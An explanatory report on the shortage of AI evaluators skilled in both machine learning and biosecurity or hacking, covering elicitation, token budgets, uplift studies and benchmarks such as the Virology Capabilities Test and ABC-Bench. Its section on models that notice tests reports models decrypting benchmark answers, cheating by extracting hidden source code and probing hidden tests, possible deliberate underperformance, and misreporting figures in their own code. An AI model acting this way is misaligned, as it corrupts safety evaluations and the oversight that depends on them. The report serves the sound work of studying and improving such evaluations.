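# The shortage of AI evaluators who know both machine learning and biosecurity or hacking

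## What dangerous-capability evaluators do and who employs them

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm. Evaluators usually test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Definitions of the frontier vary. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes any general-purpose model no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of capability tests. It defines the frontier by capability rather than computing power or money spent because capability bears more directly on risk.

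Evaluators began with biology and hacking largely because an attack in either field could do so much damage. The UK government's testing body, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until 14 February 2025), concentrates its misuse work on chemical and biological capabilities and on cyber offence. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* says that harms in these areas "could be particularly large in scale", and that the institute also favours areas where government has its own expertise, especially national security.

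The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI), published in 2025, lists four risks that every developer who signs it must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; large-scale cyberattacks; loss of human control over a model; and harmful manipulation of people. The European Commission, in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, describes the Code as a voluntary tool that helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act. For both weapons and hacking, the Code covers models that make a skilled attacker more destructive and models that lower "the barriers to entry". A person without training might gain far more from a model's help than a state weapons laboratory that already has specialists, and much of an evaluator's work is finding out how much a model helps such a person.

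### One evaluation, from question to decision

To find out whether a new model could coach someone with little training through laboratory work on a dangerous virus, evaluators first ask who that person is, what stops them today, and which of those obstacles a model could remove. UK AISI calls this step risk modelling, and its staff note that it often requires highly sensitive information about attackers and their methods. The aim is to set a capability threshold in advance, which is a specific ability that should trigger some action to reduce the risk if the model has it.

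Evaluators then build a proxy, a safer task that should require the same abilities as making a weapon, because they cannot ask the model to help make a weapon and then check whether it works. They need a domain expert, such as a virologist or a penetration tester (someone organisations pay to break into their own computer systems), to check that the proxy requires those abilities. If the threat is a novice, the questions should be worded as a novice would word them, and UK AISI suggests taking them from recorded conversations between novices and AI systems.

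The evaluators then run the model. A single plain prompt may show much less than the model can do, so they try to get its best performance through prompts, tools, repeated attempts or further training, a process called elicitation. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and a refusal can look the same as inability in the scores. The European Code therefore requires developers to give evaluation teams access to the model version with the fewest safeguards.

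Multiple-choice questions are easy to score. For open-ended questions, domain experts write a rubric listing what a correct answer must contain, and a second language model grades the answers against it. Evaluators calibrate this automatic grader against human experts' grades.

To interpret a model's score on a test, evaluators collect a baseline, the score of human experts or novices on the same test. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), frontier models score about 52% on the Virology Capabilities Test, a question set from the non-profit SecureBio. The expert baseline is about 22%. Collecting a baseline is itself a small experiment, and the result depends on how long the human subjects have, whether they may use the internet, and whether they have an incentive to try hard.

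The last step is to judge how dangerous the model is, which test scores alone cannot settle. A model that beats experts on virology questions may still be of little use to a novice at a laboratory bench. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* concludes that biology does not yet have a single test equivalent to the cyber range (a simulated network for the model to attack) used to evaluate hacking. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported that its Mythos model scored above the 75th percentile of human participants on a test of designing biological sequences, but treated the result as an "early indicator, necessary but not sufficient" for one of its chemical and biological thresholds. When a model crosses a threshold, the developer adds safeguards and then assesses whether the remaining risk is acceptable. UK AISI's staff describe their results as only a snapshot because they consider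 the science too young to certify any model as safe.

Evaluators have limited time because testing a model is most useful before its release. UK AISI therefore tests in tiers. Automated tests take a few days. If they reveal something worrying, a second round with more manual work takes one to two weeks, and the deepest assessments take several weeks. The European Code gives 20 business days as a suitable minimum for most evaluations.

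### The main types of test

Question sets are the cheapest type of evaluation. Evaluators give the model a fixed list of questions and grade the answers automatically, so they can cover many topics. The Virology Capabilities Test is one example. UK AISI's staff warn against drawing strong conclusions from automated tests alone, because answering a list of questions does not resemble the way people use a model.

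In an agent task, the model receives tools and works through many steps by itself. Hacking evaluations commonly use capture-the-flag challenges, in which evaluators hide a "flag" in a target computer system. A model that finds the flag has shown that it could get in, and a program can check the result.

In expert red-teaming, a domain expert works with the model for an extended period, either following the defined steps of a scenario or starting from a broad goal and seeing how far the model will help. This gives more detailed results than automated testing, but it takes so much expert time that UK AISI usually tests each scenario only once.

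An uplift study measures how much better people perform a task with a model than without it. One group uses the model, and another uses ordinary tools such as internet search. This method comes closest to measuring how much a model would help someone cause harm, but it is slow and hard to design well, particularly because the task must reveal something about weapons without being harmful itself.

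Results from uplift studies have changed a good deal in a short time. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), where CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, includes a table of them. A 2024 trial with 15 red-team groups found no significant difference between teams with a language model and teams with only the web. Anthropic found none either in a 2024 trial of its Claude 3 model with 30 experts. For the later Claude Opus 4, Anthropic reported an uplift ratio of 2.53, meaning that people with the model scored about two and a half times as high as people without it. In a 2026 study of 57 novices, those with access to models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without. The tasks differed, so these figures don't establish a trend. The novices also worked at computers, and the table's small trials in real laboratories,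 with eight and ten participants, showed no clear effect in either direction.

### Who employs evaluators

Developers employ their own evaluators, who carry out the basic risk assessment of a new model. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body of the leading developers, reports in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that these internal teams usually test for dangerous capabilities first and then test the safeguards. They know the model better than any outsider can, but they work for a company that wants to release it. Brundage and colleagues point to the pressure on such teams to narrow a test's scope or sign off early to meet a launch date.

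The alternative is a third-party evaluator, an organisation that tests a model it did not build. According to the Frontier Model Forum, outsiders can check a developer's results by repeating or reviewing its tests, apply their own methods, or provide specialist knowledge that the developer's staff lack. The Forum adds that few organisations can yet do this rigorously and securely. Those that can are mostly government institutes, non-profits and commercial contractors.

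UK AISI is the main British employer. It has built up its testing team since November 2023 and tests some models before release under agreements with their developers. It has also published Inspect, the open-source software in which it writes its tests. Its American counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. It opened as the AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. By October 2026 it had become the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the name on its official NIST page. The newest name follows the federal government's switch from "artificial intelligence" to "super intelligence", which Terrill (2026) reported in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*.

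CAISSI makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of national-security risks. Its stated priorities are cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also works with the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the intelligence agencies. As CAISI, its previous name, it tested open-weight Chinese models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. Brundage and colleagues credit UK AISI and CAISI with finding safety problems that developers fixed before releasing their models.

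The US centre also writes guidance on evaluation methods. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on a draft about automated tests until March 2026, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) opened a draft on uplift for comment until 22 February 2027. Because the profession is still drafting its basic methods, it has little settled material for teaching newcomers. The centre's independence is also in some doubt, because the White House recently had the centre's officials asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

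Among the non-profits, METR is best known for measuring how long and complex a task AI agents can complete on their own. It has also put a sample safety framework in the public domain, with a section on what makes an evaluation team qualified (METR, 2025). SecureBio works on biological risk, and developers and researchers now commonly use its virology test as a reference point.

Commercial contractors build tests for governments and developers. Scale AI, a testing and evaluation company, signed a joint research agreement with the US centre in February 2025. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes the first product, DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Experts compiled the questions, reviewers with doctoral-level training checked them, and Scale ran about 30 frontier models on them. The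 best reached about 67% accuracy. The models often identified a question as potentially dangerous and answered it anyway.

Scale and the government each supplied part of the expertise needed for DualChem. Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that the company brought skill in building evaluations and the government brought knowledge of the risks. The government chose chemistry as the subject, and Fenkell thinks it must also be the one to interpret the results.

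### The two halves of the work

A model that fails a question about laboratory work may lack the knowledge, or it may have refused to answer. A bug in the testing software may also have cut its answer short, or a faulty rubric may have marked a correct answer wrong. An engineer who knows language models will recognise the refusal and the bug but may never suspect the rubric, while a virologist will see the fault in the rubric but may mistake the refusal for ignorance. A dual-skilled evaluator, who can both design tests in a dangerous field and run rigorous elicitation, has a chance of catching all three problems.

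European rules call for both kinds of skill but don't require one person to have both. Under the *Code of Practice for GPAI*, evaluation teams must "combine technical expertise with relevant domain knowledge". Evidence of expertise can be a relevant doctorate, three years of work in the field, or having published an evaluation method. An outside evaluator must have significant expertise in the risk and experience testing models. The evaluator may be an organisation, so one that employs a virologist and an engineer would qualify. The Frontier Model Forum similarly expects assessors who repeat a developer's tests to combine technical proficiency in AI with a biologist's or cybersecurity specialist's knowledge.

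Evaluators disagree about whether a pair of specialists, one in machine learning and one in biosecurity or hacking, works as well as one person with both skills. If it does, the shortage of such people matters less. Pairs are much easier to assemble, but the two specialists have to explain to each other what a result means, which takes time out of a testing window that may last only a week or two. Somebody also has to notice when they have misunderstood each other.

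Under the Code, a signatory may proceed without a qualified outside evaluator if it searches early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and still cannot appoint one. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable. A lack of qualified people can therefore mean that a frontier model reaches the public with no outside test of its most dangerous abilities.

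Few people can do both the machine learning and the biosecurity or hacking parts of an evaluator's work. Pay may be one reason, since people with these skills can earn well elsewhere. Two other possible reasons are more specific to this field. Some of the work requires a security clearance, which is a government's permission, after vetting, to see classified information. Much of what an evaluator needs to know also carries an information hazard, a risk that arises from spreading true information, such as details that would help an attacker. This limits what anyone can teach openly. Employers have responded mainly by contracting outside experts and backing programmes that train new evaluators.

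## The machine-learning half of the job: getting a model to show what it can do

A language model's score on a hard task depends on how well the evaluator draws out its abilities. Attackers can also work at this, and they may have months to do it, while an evaluator may have two weeks. The AI Security Institute wrote in its early lessons that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to get as much out of a model as a motivated attacker would.

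### Preparing the model and its tools

Evaluators begin by getting a version of the model with as few safeguards as possible, so that refusals don't lower its score. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, OpenAI provided the final version and a "railfree" one, apparently without the usual guardrails. METR also received the model's raw chain of thought, the text it produces while working toward an answer (METR, 2026).

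An evaluator has to know which versions of a model to ask for and recognise the refusals that remain, since a model can refuse by answering vaguely or leaving out a step. People can learn to spot these refusals by comparing a public version's answers with an unrestricted version's. Developers share unrestricted versions with few outsiders, so a newcomer will usually need a job at a developer or an official tester to get the practice.

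The next step is to work on the prompt, the text that sets out the task. Evaluators try different wordings and instructions, and adjust settings such as temperature, which controls how much the model's answers vary between attempts. Tuning prompts on the questions used for the final score overstates the model's ability, so UK AISI keeps separate tasks for tuning and testing. This is standard practice in machine learning, and anyone trained in experimental method can learn it by working through public question sets in Inspect, the institute's free testing software. Knowing when to stop is harder, because more tailoring makes a model look better, and UK AISI regards the right amount as an open question.

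Tasks with many steps also require agent software, called a scaffold or harness, that lets the model run commands and read files and returns the results to it. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and a long task exceeds that limit. For the experiments in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, UK AISI added a compaction tool, which lets the model keep track of more of its earlier work within the same space. The institute could not say how much of the improvement on long tasks came from the software and how much from the models.

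Building a scaffold is software engineering, and programmers learn it by building agents and finding out where they get stuck. Some of this knowledge applies to only one model. OpenAI sent METR a guide to setting up Codex, OpenAI's agent software, which suggests that outsiders might not find the best setup on their own. Newcomers don't have to write everything themselves. METR has open-sourced Hawk, its platform for running evaluations in the cloud at very large scale. Its intended users include at least one government unit, according to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026).

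Fine-tuning, which means training the model further on examples from the field under test, takes the most specialised skill. The evaluator has to prepare data, run the training and check that the model hasn't just memorised answers. People can practise on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Researchers know little about how much fine-tuning raises a dangerous-capability score. In a 2025 call for research proposals, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy asked whether fine-tuning can reliably correct for weak elicitation and for sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance by a model. It also asked how easily someone could use fine-tuning to lower a model's score on a dangerous-capability test without detection.

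### How many attempts, and how long

A model can give different answers to the same request, so one failure is weak evidence that it can't do a task. If each attempt is independent and succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. When p is 5%, that chance is 40% for ten attempts and 92% for fifty.

Suppose the evaluator uses a clumsy prompt and agent software that loses track of long jobs, and that this cuts p, the chance that an attempt succeeds, to 0.5%. Ten attempts would then produce a success only about 5% of the time. The other 95% of the time, the evaluator would record a score of zero on a task that a better-equipped attacker would very probably complete in fifty attempts. Running the weak set-up more often is a poor remedy, because it would take about 600 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing a success, against 59 with the good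 set-up. Even the good set-up needs a fair number of attempts, since a model that succeeds on a quarter of its attempts will still fail ten times in a row about 6% of the time.

The formula applies to a single task. An average of 5% across twenty tasks could mean that the model always solves one of them and never solves the others, in which case repetition adds nothing. Attempts at a task may fail for the same reason each time, so they are not always independent. An attacker must also be able to tell which attempt worked. In hacking this is usually clear at once from the target computer, but in biology it may take laboratory work.

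The length of each attempt matters as well. Evaluators measure it in tokens, short pieces of text that are often parts of words, and stop a run when it reaches a set number. Until late 2025 the limit made little difference in hacking tests, because many models got stuck early and extra tokens only added cost. UK AISI and the security company Irregular found that newer models could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual limit. Models solved about 8% of the institute's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. Each doubling of the limit added about the same amount to the success rate.

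UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* extended the experiment to other subjects. Two of the results below use the 80% time horizon, which is the length of task at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

| Test | Change in token budget | Change in result |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking tasks, best current models | 2.5 million to 50 million | 80% time horizon rises from about 2 hours to about 14 |
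| Hacking tasks, one recent model | 2.5 million to 50 million | 80% time horizon rises from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours |
| Software engineering | 1 million to 10 million | Performance rises by about 25% |
| Mathematics and academic questions | 1 million to as much as 5 million | Performance rises by about 22% |
| HealthBench, a test on health questions | Within the usual budget | Every model reaches a plateau |

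The institute estimates that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person one minute, millions for an hour-long task, and billions for a week of work. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest and hardest tasks first. It also makes progress look slower, because newer models gain more from a higher limit than older ones do. For models released over the past year, the institute's estimated trend in hacking ability was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

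These gains seem to depend on whether the model can check its own work, for instance by running code or testing an exploit, which would explain the flat result on HealthBench. Even in software the pattern may not always hold, since UK AISI noted earlier METR results in which scaling did not seem to continue on every engineering task. It looks firmer in hacking, where *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models on two simulated networks and found no budget at which performance stopped rising.

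An evaluator chooses a token budget by running the model at several limits and plotting the results. If the curve is still climbing at the largest limit, the score is only a lower bound on the model's ability. Irregular also suggests measuring cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This is high at small budgets, where almost nothing works, and falls as the budget grows. It rises again when extra tokens only prolong attempts that have already gone wrong. At UK AISI's 50-million-token limit, a run cost about $10 on average. At that price, an attacker with a 5% success rate would expect to pay about $200 for each success. A learner could also afford to practice by repeating small versions of these experiments on public tasks. A full evaluation costs far more because it needs many tasks and several runs of each.

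### Reading transcripts and estimating uncertainty

After the runs, evaluators read the transcripts, the complete records of what the model wrote and did. They look for tools that crashed, impossible tasks, and correct answers that the grader rejected. Even well-known tests have such faults. METR removed some flawed tasks when it revised its suite of software tasks in early 2026, according to the blog post *METR Time Horizons*.

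Transcripts also contain information that a score leaves out. In June 2026 METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that every public model METR had tested had failed, but it sometimes misread subtle instructions, and on an open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success. People learn to read transcripts mainly by reading many of them. They also need some knowledge of the subject, because an odd-looking step in an attack may be a mistake or a clever shortcut.

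Evaluators then estimate how far chance could have moved the result. UK AISI uses the bootstrap, a method from introductory statistics. It draws a random sample of tasks and of runs within those tasks, recalculates the time horizon, and repeats this 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the results gives the likely range.

Estimating a model's time horizon works badly when the model solves nearly every task. The longest tasks in UK AISI's hacking suite take up to 12 hours, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded on them almost every time, so their estimated ranges became very wide at the upper end. METR has had the same trouble. The tasks behind its original estimates mostly took human contractors eight hours or less, according to its *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported that METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at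 about 12 hours, with a 95% range from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's horizons are for a 50% success rate, so they are not directly comparable with UK AISI's. METR could not set an upper limit for Mythos 5 and concluded that it would need more hard tasks.

A statistician new to AI could run the bootstrap but might miss errors it cannot detect. METR measures a task's difficulty by how long people take to do it, and treats each time as exact. The pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in those times, which widened the ranges around METR's estimates by 14%. A systematic error in the times as large as the usual difference between people would move the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the estimated rate of progress changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Someone who had organised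 human baselines would probably have suspected the completion times sooner.

### Models that notice the test, and models that cheat

On 20 November 2026 METR published an update on how well public models perform AI research and development tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities are also getting harder to measure. The update added tasks that take people much longer, and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one of them, models had to design new AI evaluations. METR's researchers scored the designs and found none clearly useful, so people still have to design the tests. Open-ended tasks also demand more of the staff who mark them, because no program can check the answer.

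Models can also recognise that they are being tested, which makes their abilities harder to measure and can raise or lower their scores. The blog post *AI is Getting Wiser and Less Dumb* (2026), citing an Anthropic report, describes how Claude Opus 4.6 suspected that a question in a web-search test called BrowseComp was artificial, then identified the test and decrypted the answers. Recognising the test would have raised the score in that case, but a model that recognised a dangerous-capability test might do badly on purpose.

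Anthropic has measured how often a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour. Its reviewers used interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal states, on transcripts of behaviour audits. They linked test awareness to a specific choice in 43% of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Opus 5.5, another recent model. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company gave almost no estimate of how much, or in which direction, awareness changed behaviour. The audits tested conduct, so the figures don't show that either model hid any ability.

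An evaluator can check a model's reasoning for signs that it is deliberately underperforming. In 2025, METR used another AI to review GPT-5's reasoning. The review helped METR judge that the model was unlikely to be underperforming strategically, and it exposed many cases of cheating, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). But a model can be aware of a test without mentioning it in its reasoning. To detect this, evaluators need access to the model's internals and someone trained in interpretability, which is a separate research speciality.

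Cheating can make a score nearly meaningless. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In its June 2026 evaluation, GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected rate of cheating of any public model that METR had tested with its standard agent software. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. In another it packed exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how it treated the cheating runs, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. METR's staff also believe that an evaluator's prompts can affect how often a model cheats.

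The two difficulties can combine. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), the pseudonymous researcher peralice gave models a task with a tempting illicit shortcut, with and without an opening line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but made little difference to the earlier Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and covered one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the result holds up, a model that rarely cheats in an evaluation may be behaving that way because it has recognised the test.

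When peralice skimmed the runs that an automatic grader had marked as cheating, the model's explanations were so plausible that the grader seemed wrong. Closer reading showed that the model had misreported numbers in its own code. Catching this takes the programming skill to check a model's account of its work against the work itself, and the patience to do so when the account sounds right.

As testing gets harder, outside evaluators rely more on what developers tell them. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) drew mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR also had ten business days of access to the model and ran a few tests of its own. It concluded, primarily from one test and information from Anthropic, that Mythos 5.2 was a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on checkable tasks. Anthropic reviewed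 and edited the summary before METR approved the final text (METR, 2026). Such evaluators need to know which questions to ask a developer and which of the answers they can check.

### A falsely reassuring result

Suppose a company asks several penetration testers, none of whom has worked with language models, whether a new model could break into a corporate network. They build a realistic test and can judge every step of an attack. They use the public version of the model in its ordinary software, allow it 10 million tokens, and try each task once. The model refuses one task and runs out of tokens on another. It fails a few more that it might have solved on a second or third attempt. The testers record all of these as failures and report that the model can't break into a corporate network. Their knowledge of hacking makes the report more convincing, even though their mistakes were in how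 they ran the model.

UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to get through The Last Ones, a simulated network. No model the institute tested finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a team that stopped every run at 10 million would have reported, accurately, that every model failed.

Biologists would be more likely to go wrong by missing refusals, writing poor prompts or making too few attempts. If extra tokens help little where a model cannot check its own work, these mistakes probably do more damage in biology than a low token limit. Expert red-teaming at UK AISI is at risk of them because it usually involves a single try at each scenario. Each session contains many exchanges, which give the model more than one chance, but an expert who doesn't know when to rephrase a request or start again may get little out of them.

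Underestimating a model matters most near a capability threshold. UK AISI gives the illustration of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. A developer who sees only the lower figure may release the model without the safeguards that the higher one would have required. Overestimates are easier to catch, because people read the transcript to see how a model achieved a surprising success. They have less reason to check a failure they hoped for. UK AISI wants evaluators to publish their limits on tokens, turns, cost and time, so that readers can tell a weak model from a constrained test. Some organisations now do this, but the practice is not yet consistent.

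## The biological half: writing and judging tests of weapons-relevant biology

Evaluators can seldom check an answer about biology as quickly as a hacking attempt, so a biology test is only as good as the biologists who chose its questions and decided which answers to accept.

### Choosing questions and answers

Making a biological weapon would take many steps, and a model's help matters less at steps that textbooks already cover or that depend on equipment advice can't supply. Biologists look for the steps where people get stuck and good advice would help. Cai (2025), in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, explains that SecureBio builds each test to measure one capability and groups several tests to cover one route to an attack. The team can regroup the tests if another route starts to look more likely. Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Bench*, recommend drawing on past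 bioterrorist attempts as well as on what new technology makes possible.

Biologists also decide which requests are dangerous. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of whether models refuse such requests. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote its 542 prompts, and each prompt had to pass three rounds of expert review. Some prompts ask for help that no member of the public should get, while others are harmless questions about alarming subjects. A person without training in biology could easily confuse the two.

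The answer to a good question is also hard to look up, because an attacker doesn't need a model to find what a search engine would. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, criticise ProtocolQA, a well-known test, on these grounds. Its makers inserted errors into published laboratory instructions and asked models to spot them. An attacker could read the correct published version, and the invented errors may not resemble the ones people make. Someone who has had many experiments fail has a better idea of which errors are realistic.

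The answer key can be harder to get right than the question. When an experiment fails, several explanations may sound reasonable although only one is true. The biologist has to pick the answer that would work in the lab, then write the rubric so that an automatic grader marks the same answer correct.

### Knowledge that is hard to write down

Much of this judgement rests on tacit knowledge, which people find hard to put into words. Some of it is physical, or somatic, such as the hand movements that keep a sample free of contamination, and people acquire it by doing the work. Other tacit knowledge is more like a habit of mind, such as a sense of which cause to suspect first when a result looks odd. People could write this second kind down, but according to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, it tends to stay in lab meetings and hallway conversations.

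Laboratory skill takes years to acquire because the feedback is slow. A procedure may take days, and a mistake on the first day may not show until the last. The failure could then have several causes, and a beginner often needs an experienced colleague to suggest which is likely. Someone learning a week-long technique can manage at most a few dozen attempts in a year, whereas someone learning elicitation can run a hacking test for about $10 and repeat it many times in a week.

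People who doubt that AI will help amateurs make weapons often argue that a model can't teach hand skills, or somatic knowledge, through text. Ho and Berg think this argument is somewhat overstated, because expert virologists don't seem to rank hand skills far above other obstacles, such as access to a well-equipped laboratory. They agree, though, that question sets generally don't test hand skills and that only trials in real laboratories could settle the matter.

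### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio built the Virology Capabilities Test with the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, and released it in April 2025. The test was meant to measure how well a model can give the kind of troubleshooting help a virologist gets from colleagues. Each question describes a laboratory problem, usually with a picture, and the model has to find the cause or choose the next step. The team chose virology methods that could be used in medicine or in attacks, and left out a small amount of material it judged too hazardous.

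The question writers were virologists with at least one year of graduate-level research experience and an average of just under six. SecureBio recruited them by email and at the annual meeting of the American Society for Virology, where staff could explain the project in person. The 68 contributors wrote more than 500 questions from their own laboratory experience. Other experts then reviewed and edited each question, and neither writers nor reviewers knew who the others were. The team then removed any question that non-experts could answer with a web search, which left 322 questions, 221 of them with an image. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), a commentary by people who worked on the test, puts the number of virologists at 57, and neither account explains the difference.

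For the baseline, virologists with internet access answered only questions in their stated specialities and averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8% on the whole test. Because each expert saw only some of the questions, the team also compared each model with each expert on that expert's questions. On this comparison, o3 beat 94% of the virologists, and an older model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, beat the median virologist.

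Later models have scored higher, at about 52%. Novices also do much better on the test with a model's help. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), the study of 57 novices mentioned earlier, those with ordinary internet access averaged 5.1% on the virology questions and those with models averaged 27.7%. The second figure is above the virologists' 22.1%, though the novices and virologists did not necessarily answer the same questions.

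Every answer in the key is the consensus of a few virologists. SecureBio attributes the experts' low score to individuals being worse than expected at finding that consensus. Models are surprisingly good at it, which SecureBio explains by saying they have absorbed the scattered advice of hundreds of specialists. But the team also found a few questions on which models consistently disagreed with the key. Because the average specialist agrees with the key only about a fifth of the time, the expert baseline can't show which side is right. A high score is good evidence that a model gives the advice a panel of virologists would give, and somewhat weaker evidence that the advice would work.

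A developer also has to decide what score should cause alarm. AI Frontiers warns that some companies are setting thresholds so high that a practising virologist, who knows enough to do serious harm, would fall below them.

The project needed many virologists and relatively little machine learning, since running models on a fixed list of questions is simple. The question writers didn't have to know anything about language models, and few seem to have had much practice using them. SecureBio asked some participants about this, and almost all expected that a model that matched them on such questions would greatly speed up their research, but none said they used language models in their work at the time.

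### ABC-Bench

The virology test measures advice given in a single reply, whereas ABC-Bench (Agentic Bio-Capabilities Benchmark) gives a model software tools to do the work itself. Liu and colleagues, a team of six from SecureBio and Active Site, an organisation that runs laboratory trials, published it in 2026, and major AI companies have used it on their own models. The benchmark has three tasks: designing DNA fragments that will join into a longer sequence, disguising a sequence so that DNA suppliers' safety checks miss it, and writing code for a laboratory robot that joins DNA. The team chose these tasks as steps on one possible path to a hazardous sequence, and withheld the prompt for the disguise task.

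A program scores the results and gives partial credit for each criterion met. The experts who supplied the baseline had a doctorate in a relevant field or equivalent industry experience, at least a year of laboratory work with DNA, and at least two years of programming in Python. They earned $200 per task, had up to five hours for each, and could not use AI. Together they spent 175 hours. The team ran each of eight models ten times on each task.

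| Task | Experts | Experts' mean score | Models' mean scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing DNA fragments | 12 | 33% | 70% to 100% |
| Disguising a sequence | 13 | 22% | 39% to 78% (four models) |
| Programming the robot | 9 | 20% | 51% to 100% |

Only four models have a score on the disguise task because the others refused all or nearly all of it. Liu and colleagues worded the prompt to hide its purpose, but Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 recognised it anyway and refused every time. The test therefore does not show how well those three can do its most dangerous task. An evaluator experienced in elicitation would ask the developers for versions without safeguards.

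The experts' scores probably also understate their ability. Most biologists would design DNA fragments by hand or with a dedicated tool, but ABC-Bench makes this a programming task because that suits models. Several experts made coding errors despite having two years of Python experience. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this probably lowered the baseline, and they would let experts use their usual tools next time. They also suspect that feedback after the first task would have raised later scores. The models' lead over working biologists is therefore probably smaller than the gap in the table, although the best models' scores on two of the tasks are near perfect regardless of the baseline.

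The team then tested the robot task in a real laboratory. A person photographed the robot with a webcam, told OpenAI's o4-mini model which samples were where, and ran the code it wrote. When the code failed to compile, the person pasted in the error message and asked for a correction. All three attempts produced the right DNA, which the team confirmed by sequencing. The model did better than in simulation, probably because in simulation it often didn't check its own work, whereas in the laboratory a person sent back its errors until the code ran. Three runs of one standard technique are a small sample, but they suggest that the simulated score was too low, and for a reason unrelated to biology.

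Building ABC-Bench required skill in both biology and machine learning. Its developers had to know which laboratory steps matter and what a correct result looks like, and how to equip an agent with tools, recognise refusals and score its output automatically. The experts who provided the human baseline needed programming as well as biology, but that didn't make them dual-skilled evaluators, because someone who can write Python doesn't necessarily know how to draw out a model's abilities.

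### Novices in a real laboratory

Neither test can show whether an untrained person would get further at a laboratory bench with a model's help. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of this question. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. They randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

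The trial ran from June to August 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions. Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory, and their only instruction was safety training and a four-hour introduction to language models. They had five tasks: accurate pipetting, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. Together these stand in for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers gave participants goals but no methods, and participants had to choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

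The main measure was whether a participant completed the three central tasks, on cells, DNA and virus. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), and five of the 76 without them (6.6%). No single task showed a significant difference either, although the group with models had a higher success rate on four of the five. The gap was largest on growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates on that task were 79.7% and 62.5%, a statistically significant difference. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

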